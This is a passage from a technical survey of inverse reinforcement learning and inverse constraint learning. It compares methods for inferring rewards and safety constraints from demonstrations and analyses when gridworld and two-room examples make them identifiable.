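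The guarantee also doesn't extend to soft constraints, where new dynamics can bring a visit to a costly state within the budget. Yue and colleagues still prefer a learned cost in this case because changes in the reward don't affect it.

Both approaches, reward corrections and learned costs, were tested in four gridworlds, each with an original and a new version. The new versions raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15, and the share of random actions from 5 to 10 per cent. The reward corrections were faster to learn but led to unsafe policies in the new versions. The learned costs led to policies that avoided violations and came close to the expert's reward. The corrections were at a disadvantage in these tests, because the reward at the goal rose by a factor of up to 15 while the penalties stayed the same.

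Hugessen and colleagues defend the simpler approach by separating how an observer learns the correction from how a new agent uses it. In a new task, an agent can treat the learned correction as a constraint cost and find a new multiplier for it. In the earlier single-state example with a cap of three quarters, adding the learned correction (0, −0.90) to a higher reward led the agent to exceed the cap. If the agent instead treats (0, 0.90) as a cost with a threshold of 0.68, the expert's total, it stays within the cap. Hugessen and colleagues therefore conclude that learning the constraint through IRL doesn't make it less transferable.

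This argument requires the learned term to behave like a cost. Hugessen and colleagues encourage non-negative values and penalise any cost on state-action pairs that the expert used. The penalty is right for strict prohibitions but would be wrong for an expert with a budget, who does incur some cost.

The experiments used five simulated robots with constraints that mostly concerned position. They measured the reward up to the first violation and the share of episodes with at least one violation. Ordinary IRL already had a lower violation rate than an existing ICRL method on most of the summary statistics. A version with three refinements also earned significantly more reward. The refinements were the penalty on the expert's pairs, separate value estimates for reward and cost, and periodic resets of the network's last layer.

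Both the refined method and the ICRL method had almost no violations, even when 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations for one robot contained violations. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge that the results varied a lot between runs and that the two methods used different algorithms to train the policy, and they don't conclude that IRL is always better. The experiments trained and tested agents on the same tasks, so they support the simpler training method but not the claim about transfer.

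The dispute is therefore partly about different uses of the same learned function. The results of Yue and colleagues are a good reason not to add an old correction to a new reward, but they don't show that a correction learned by IRL would fail if the new agent treated it as a constraint.

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, combine the two approaches and don't assume that the reward is known. Their method first uses IRL to learn a total reward, then splits it into a task reward and a remainder, which it treats as the constraint. To choose the task reward, it searches a class that the user defines through features, looking for the reward whose policy is closest to the policy for the total reward.

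In one task from Jang and colleagues, a robot carries an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The class of task rewards uses only the positions of the tray and the goal, so anything the method learns about tilting has to go into the remainder of the reward. To reuse the constraint, the method caps each step's cost at the highest cost in the demonstrations. Jang and colleagues trained the method on 32 demonstrations with one object and tested it in 6,000 simulated environments with three types of object. Across their three kinds of simulated task, it achieved up to 72 per cent higher success rates than the next-best method in new scenarios. They also demonstrated it on a real robot arm.

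The method relies on the features to separate the task reward from the constraint, because behaviour alone can't determine the split. If the class of task rewards contained every possible reward, it would include the total reward, which would match the policy perfectly and leave nothing for the constraint. If a user included the tilt angle among the features, the method might learn a task reward that already discourages tilting and a constraint that barely limits it. The user therefore doesn't need to know the exact reward, but does need to know which quantities belong to the task.

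### Preferences and safe Q-values in 2026

Demonstrations are hard to collect, and a person may find it easier to compare two trajectories than to demonstrate a safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers the constraint from such comparisons. Methods of this kind usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory to another depends on the difference between their scores. The paper finds that popular versions of this model underestimate risk because safety costs are asymmetric and heavy-tailed, with low costs for most trajectories and very high costs for a few. It reports that its alternative model leads to safer policies with higher rewards than existing methods.

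Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, don't try to recover the constraint. They object to methods that judge a trajectory by multiplying the classifier's outputs for all its steps. A 100-step trajectory with an output of 0.99 at each step scores only 0.37, so the agent can become too cautious. A high reward can also compensate for serious doubt about a single step. In Malik and colleagues' probability model with β = 1, an output of 0.5 halves a trajectory's weight, but 0.69 units of extra reward offset this.

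The SafeQIL algorithm works with Q-values for individual steps. A separate discriminator network estimates how likely each state is to belong to the demonstrations. The agent receives the task reward in states that seem safe and a penalty in others. When the agent is in an unfamiliar state, the algorithm discourages Q-values higher than that of the closest demonstrated state. An action that leads back to safety can still have a good value, so the agent can learn to recover after leaving the demonstrated path.

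This approach avoids choosing among the many constraints that explain the expert, but it loses most of what made a separate constraint attractive in 2020. The Q-values combine reward, safety and dynamics, much as the tube combines failure with the car's ability to turn, so an agent would have to relearn them for a new robot or task. It could reuse only the demonstrations and perhaps the discriminator. The discriminator recognises states that resemble the demonstrations, so it may exclude safe states that the expert never had a reason to visit.

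## Reducing the ambiguity, 2023 to 2026

An observer cannot distinguish the charge for time in room 1 from the refundable entry fee by watching the same expert in the same environment, however long they watch. Telling them apart requires an assumption about the form of the function, or demonstrations from other tasks, starting states or dynamics. These additions remove different parts of the ambiguity, and some do not shrink the shaping subspace U.

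### Assuming a form for the reward

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test for whether an assumption about form is enough to identify a reward exactly (their Proposition 4.14). The observer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and writes the features as the columns of a table Φ. A second table, Ξ, holds the columns of E − γP and the costs of all the known constraints. The rank of a table is the largest number of linearly independent columns it has. If

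rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ

and the true reward belongs to the class, then it is the only reward in the class that fits the expert.

Under Slater's condition and a steep, strictly convex regulariser, two rewards that both fit can differ only by a member of U plus multiples of constraint costs, so their difference is a combination of the columns of Ξ. If both rewards belong to the class, their difference is also a combination of the columns of Φ. Under the rank condition, only the zero vector can be written both ways, so the two rewards are equal. The test is stricter than necessary because it includes inactive constraints, and an observer can run it only if they know the dynamics and the constraints.

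Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tried this in their gridworld of 36 cells and 4 actions. An action moves the agent in the intended direction 90 per cent of the time and to a random neighbouring cell otherwise. The true reward is 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere. The expert has an entropy bonus and may spend at most 2 per cent of its discounted time in each of two restricted rectangles. One class of candidate rewards has a feature for each of the 20 cells on the edge of the grid, and the other has one for each of the 36 cells. The smaller class passes the test, but the larger one fails because it contains the constant reward, which is in U, and both constraint costs, which are 1 in the restricted cells and 0 elsewhere.

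The observer knew the expert's exact occupancy measure and inferred a reward from each class, once taking the limits into account and once ignoring them. The table gives the regularised return that a planner loses by using the recovered reward.

| Features | Limits during inference | Loss under the original limits | Loss with the limits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 edge cells | Included | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
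| All 36 cells | Included | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0017 |
| 20 edge cells | Ignored | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| All 36 cells | Ignored | 0.010 | 0.59 |

When the observer ignores the limits, the larger reward class does better under the original limits and worse without them. It has a feature for every restricted cell, so the recovered reward can include a penalty for being in those cells, and this penalty remains after the limits are removed. The larger class contains the correct penalised reward exactly, so its loss of 0.010 probably comes from an optimisation that had not converged. The experiment changed only the thresholds, so it doesn't test how the recovered rewards would do under new dynamics.

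A second experiment used the 36 features and between 10 and 10,000 sampled trajectories, and limited the size of the weights. Capping the sum of the absolute weights at 1 led to much better rewards than capping their Euclidean length at 1/√2. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to sparsity, since the first cap favours weights that are mostly zero. But the true weights, two of 0.5, lie exactly on both caps, and an observer who didn't know those weights would have had to guess where to set the caps.

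The same reasoning works for a hidden cost when the reward is known, although the proposition doesn't cover that case. With one active constraint and a steep regulariser, behaviour determines the scaled cost ξc up to adding a member of U. ξc is therefore unique within a class of candidate costs if that class shares only the zero vector with U.

A class can pass this test and still be wrong. For the two-room agent with the limit of 0.45 on time in room 1, suppose one observer assumes that the cost is a multiple of (0, 0, 1, 1), and another assumes that staying always has zero cost, so that the cost has the form (0, x, 0, y). Both classes pass, but the first observer recovers 1.01 × (0, 0, 1, 1) and the second recovers 1.01 × (0, 9, 0, −9). Each answer is unique within its class and explains the expert perfectly, so neither observer could tell from the data if their assumption were wrong.

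### Assuming few changes or few features

A reward that can change over time is much more ambiguous than a fixed one, because each time step adds one undetermined number per state. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study this case for entropy-regularised agents with a finite horizon. Their gridworld has 25 cells and a horizon of 50 steps, which leaves 1,250 dimensions of the reward undetermined.

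One remedy from Shehab and colleagues is to pick the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the final time step, extending each interval for as long as some constant reward can explain the policy in it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time.

A greedy search like this could fail if a choice in a later interval ruled out a good solution in an earlier one. Potential shaping prevents that. Suppose a constant reward fits an interval, given certain values for the states at its end. If the later interval implies different values, adding the same member of U to the reward at every step makes it fit those too, and it is still constant. (The published proof changes the reward only at the last step of the interval, which would make it no longer constant. Shifting every step repairs the argument.)

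The tests used ten random rewards that each changed five times. The algorithm found all five changes when given the exact policy or 8 million trajectories, but it found an average of only 3.5 with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. Shehab and colleagues consider this an advantage because the method gives a simpler explanation when the data are uncertain. However, because the algorithm prefers few changes, it also misses real ones when there are too few data.

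Their other remedy assumes that the rewards at all time steps are combinations of the same few unknown features. If each time step's reward is a column of a table, the number of features is the table's rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the table's singular values, a standard convex substitute.

In the test, an agent's rewards for being at home and at a water source drifted over time. Shehab and colleagues inferred rewards in an open grid and used them to predict the agent's behaviour in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with cells that were hard to leave. Their log-likelihood scores were within 0.002 and 0.022 of the true reward's. A baseline that assumed a constant reward scored 0.074 and 0.106 below the true reward, even though it had the true features. The true reward had exactly the structure that the new method assumes, so the comparison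 shows how much assuming the wrong structure hurts prediction more clearly than it shows how the method would perform on a reward that fits its assumption less well.

### Experts with different tasks

One expert reveals several active constraints only as a weighted sum. Experts who have different rewards but share the same limits can separate them.

The earlier example had a single state, three actions and a cap of 0.3 on each of the second and third actions. The expert with reward (0, 2, 2) revealed only 2.29 × (0, 1, 1), which a joint cap of 0.6 on the two actions would explain equally well. For a second expert, with reward (0, 2, −1), only the cap on the second action is active, and the expert chooses (0.51, 0.30, 0.19). From this the observer calculates 2.53 × (0, 1, 0), which corresponds to the cap on the second action alone. Under a joint cap, the same expert would have taken the second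 action 57 per cent of the time. An expert with reward (0, −1, 2) reveals the cap on the third action in the same way.

The observer doesn't need to know how many constraints there are. If μ is an expert's occupancy measure and r its known reward, every permitted μ′ satisfies

⟨μ′, r − ∇f(μ)⟩ ≤ ⟨μ, r − ∇f(μ)⟩.

This is the standard first-order condition for an optimum, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recover as a special case of their theorem. Each expert therefore adds one inequality that all permitted policies obey. In the example, the three inequalities describe the permitted set exactly. In general, the inequalities also admit forbidden policies that no expert had a reason to prefer.

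*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) applies similar logic to unsafe regions. If a trajectory would have been better for the demonstrator and satisfies all the known constraints, it must break an unknown one. The method samples such trajectories and solves an integer programme for an unsafe set consistent with both these trajectories and the safe demonstrations. It pools demonstrations of different tasks, assuming that they all share the same unsafe set, just as an accident scene is unsafe for every car. The demonstrations can be suboptimal, but only by a bounded amount.

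In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim and colleagues extend IRL to look for constraints that forbid highly rewarding behaviour the expert could have chosen but didn't. Constraints learned from a single task tend to forbid everything the expert did not do, so they also use demonstrations of other tasks. For example, an expert making a sandwich may have no reason to enter a part of the kitchen that it crosses when clearing the table. Once the demonstrations include clearing the table, the constraint can't forbid going there. Experiments on simulated continuous-control tasks support the approach.

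If the rewards are unknown, the inequalities above cannot be used, but safe demonstrations still show some of what is permitted. Limits on expected total cost are linear, so any mixture of permitted occupancy measures is also permitted. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* builds its safe set from such mixtures. If the demonstrations are safe, this set contains only permitted measures, though it may not contain all of them. In the three-action example, mixtures of the three experts cover only about 7 per cent of the permitted set, whereas an observer who also knows the three rewards recovers all of it.

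Adding tasks does not shrink U, because U depends only on the dynamics and the discount factor. However many experts we observed doing different tasks in the two rooms, we could not tell whether the limit is on time in room 1 or on a refundable fee for entering it.

### Experts with different starting states

Changing where the agent starts can separate the two. Adding u = (E − γP)η to a cost leaves the permitted policies unchanged only if the threshold rises by (1 − γ)⟨ν₀, η⟩, which depends on the start distribution ν₀. If the real threshold is the same for every start distribution, most members of U become detectable. This argument follows from the rule for shifting costs and thresholds together and is not a published result.

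Suppose that the observer knows the reward, that the regulariser is steep, and that one constraint with cost c and threshold b is active from each of the start distributions ν₁, ν₂, … . The observer has recovered the equivalence class, so every candidate has the form α(c + u) with α > 0. From start νⱼ the expert's true total cost is b. Under the candidate it is

α( b + (1 − γ)⟨νⱼ, η⟩ ).

The observer can calculate this number without knowing c, by taking the inner product of the candidate with the expert's occupancy measure. A correct candidate must give the same number from every start, so ⟨νⱼ, η⟩ must be the same for all j. With n linearly independent start distributions, such as one start in each state, this is possible only if η is the same in every state, which makes u a constant.

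In the two-room example, two starting rooms are enough to distinguish the charge for time from the refundable fee. From room 0, the expert's total is 0.45 under both. From room 1, the limit is still active, because without it the agent would spend 0.83 of its time there. The total is again 0.45 under the charge but −0.55 under the fee, because an agent that starts in room 1 gets the refund without having paid the fee. An observer who knows that the threshold didn't change can therefore reject the fee.

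The remaining candidates differ from the true cost only by a constant and the factor α. Once α is known, knowing b fixes the constant. An observer who knows neither α nor b can still tell which policies the rule permits, because all these candidates, each with its matching threshold, permit the same policies under any dynamics.

Rewards cannot be tested this way, because an unconstrained entropy-regularised agent follows the same policy wherever it starts, and its behaviour does not reveal its total return. But a threshold ties a constrained agent's behaviour to an absolute level of cost.

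The derivation assumes that the threshold is the same for every start. A rule may well set a higher threshold for someone who starts in a dangerous place, and the test would then reject the correct cost. The method could also need too much data. Each additional independent start removes one dimension of η, so the gridworld would need demonstrations from 36 starts. From any start where the limit is inactive, the observer learns only that the total is below the threshold.

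### Choosing the dynamics

Changing the dynamics changes U. If an observer watches an entropy-regularised expert with the same reward in two environments, a reward that fits both times can differ from the true one only by a vector that lies in both subspaces. Constants always do, and if nothing else does, the two environments together identify the reward up to a constant. Villin and colleagues study how to choose the environments so that the learner needs as few demonstrations as possible. In a robotics laboratory, for example, changing an object's mass costs less than paying a skilled operator for another demonstration. In each round, their learner picks dynamics from a fixed list and observes the expert acting under them. It aims to find a reward that leads to nearly optimal behaviour under all the dynamics on the list.

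The method measures how much demonstrations under dynamics P reveal about each combination of reward weights. It uses the Hessian H_P of V_P(θ), the highest regularised return under P when the reward's features have weights θ. V_P has zero curvature along combinations that amount to potential shaping or that change rewards only in unreachable states. The combinations orthogonal to these form the identifiable subspace of P, which doesn't depend on θ.

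In the two rooms, for example, the difference between the refundable fee and the charge for time is (0, 9, −1, −10). This change in reward has zero curvature when the doors are reliable. If "move" from room 0 fails half the time, the curvature is positive, so the learner gains more from demonstrations with a sticking door than from further demonstrations with a reliable one.

Let H_k be the sum of the curvature tables from the first k rounds. The information gain of dynamics P is

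g_k(P) = max over v of (vᵀ H_P v) / (vᵀ H_k v),

where v ranges over the combinations of weights that at least one environment on the list can identify. The gain is large if P is informative about something the learner still knows little about. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the current reward estimate under P is at most g_k(P) times a factor that is the same for all P. The environment with the largest gain is therefore the one with the weakest guarantee, and the learner should visit it next.

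H_P depends on the true weights, and a poor estimate of them gives misleading gains. The method therefore begins with a warm-up phase that cycles through the list. Once the estimate is accurate enough, the method enters an active phase and always picks the environment with the largest estimated gain.

If the warm-up takes at most half of the rounds and the batches of demonstrations aren't too large, the worst loss across the listed environments falls as 1/n in the number of rounds n, up to logarithmic factors. The constant grows with the dimension of what the environments can jointly identify, but not with the number of environments. For a learner that keeps cycling, the corresponding bound grows with the length of the list. Under dynamics not on the list, parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals can add error that more demonstrations don't reduce.

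Villin and colleagues compared the methods on random processes with 20 states and 5 actions. Each list had ten dynamics, and the learner observed 100 trajectories. They controlled how much the dynamics differed through the principal angles between the unidentifiable subspaces, which describe the subspaces' relative orientation. With equivalent dynamics, all methods, including plain imitation, did about equally well. With equally diverse dynamics, active selection was only slightly better than cycling. Its advantage was clearest when some dynamics were similar and others were isolated. In that case, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics was 0.126 for active selection without a warm-up, 0.136 with one, 0.196 for cycling and 0.244 for learning from a single environment.

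In another test, an agent could wait in any of three goal cells, and the learner could choose among 100 mazes with randomly placed walls. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 trajectories to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. The paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but its proof doesn't cover the variant without a warm-up. The version with a warm-up, which took up a third of the budget, caught up after about 60 trajectories.

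The learner often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. An expert with an entropy bonus wanders evenly through such a maze, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward. In a solvable maze, the goals also influence the expert's path, so this is harder to infer.

The guarantees assume that the reward is linear in known features, that the learner knows the strength of the entropy bonus, and that the expert is optimal. If the expert is suboptimal, the bounds gain an error term proportional to the suboptimality. The experiments cover only small processes in which the learner can compute everything exactly.

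The method also assumes that the reward is the same in every environment, so it can't be applied directly to a hidden constraint. A constrained agent behaves as if its reward were r − ξc, and the multiplier ξ changes with the dynamics. For the two-room agent with the limit of 0.45, ξ is 1.01 when the doors are reliable and 0.44 when "move" from room 0 fails half the time, because the agent is then less inclined to exceed the limit. An active method for constraints would have to estimate one shared cost and a separate multiplier for each environment.

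### Averaging over what remains

An observer with no further information can accept the ambiguity and look for a policy that does reasonably well across the rewards that fit the observed behaviour (the feasible set). Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, distinguish three approaches. Most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set, though it may be the wrong one. Others optimise for the worst case in the set, which can produce very cautious policies and be hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli instead minimise the average loss over the set.

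Because a policy's return is linear in the reward, maximising its average return over the feasible set is the same as planning with the average reward, or centroid. The feasible set is unbounded, so the average can only be taken over a bounded part of it, and the result depends on which part. The usual choice is to limit every entry of the reward to between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies, because more of the rewards within these limits make those policies optimal. They instead limit the values of states and the advantages of actions, which gives every policy the same weight.

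For an optimal deterministic expert, the centroid is then 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. For an entropy-regularised expert, it is log π, up to scale and a constant. The observer can estimate both from demonstrations alone, without knowing the dynamics. If a deterministic expert visits each of 20 states in at least a tenth of its trajectories, 60 trajectories are enough to find its centroid exactly with 95 per cent confidence.

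But log π is the short-sighted agent's reward and contains no more information than a cloned policy, so planning with it amounts to repeating the expert's actions wherever possible. In the simulations, when the arrow actions in a grid move the agent in the opposite direction, the planner still favours the expert's actions, regardless of where they now lead.

This helps with some changes to the environment but not others. For the entropy-regularised agent that earns 1 for staying in room 1, the centroid is (−1.09, −0.41, −0.17, −1.86). If "move" from room 0 starts to fail half the time, a planner that uses the centroid as its reward keeps trying the door and then stays in room 1, which is the correct behaviour. If the two actions swap their effects, the planner chooses "move" forever, which now keeps it in room 0, where it earns nothing. With the true reward, it would choose "stay" every time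 and earn 0.47.

Averaging is even less suitable for hidden constraints. Suppose a policy's total is 0.9 under one candidate cost and 0 under another. The average of 0.45 is within a threshold of 0.45, but the policy incurs twice the permitted cost if the first candidate is right. A cautious agent would have to respect every candidate, and this is very restrictive when the dynamics have changed. Writing P′ for the new dynamics, adding (E − γP)η to the cost and adjusting the threshold turns the limit into

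⟨μ, c⟩ + γ⟨μ, (P′ − P)η⟩ ≤ b.

Since η can be arbitrarily large in either direction, a policy can satisfy all the candidates only if the second term is zero for every η. In the two rooms with the sticking door, the only policy that meets this condition is to stay in room 0 and never try the door.
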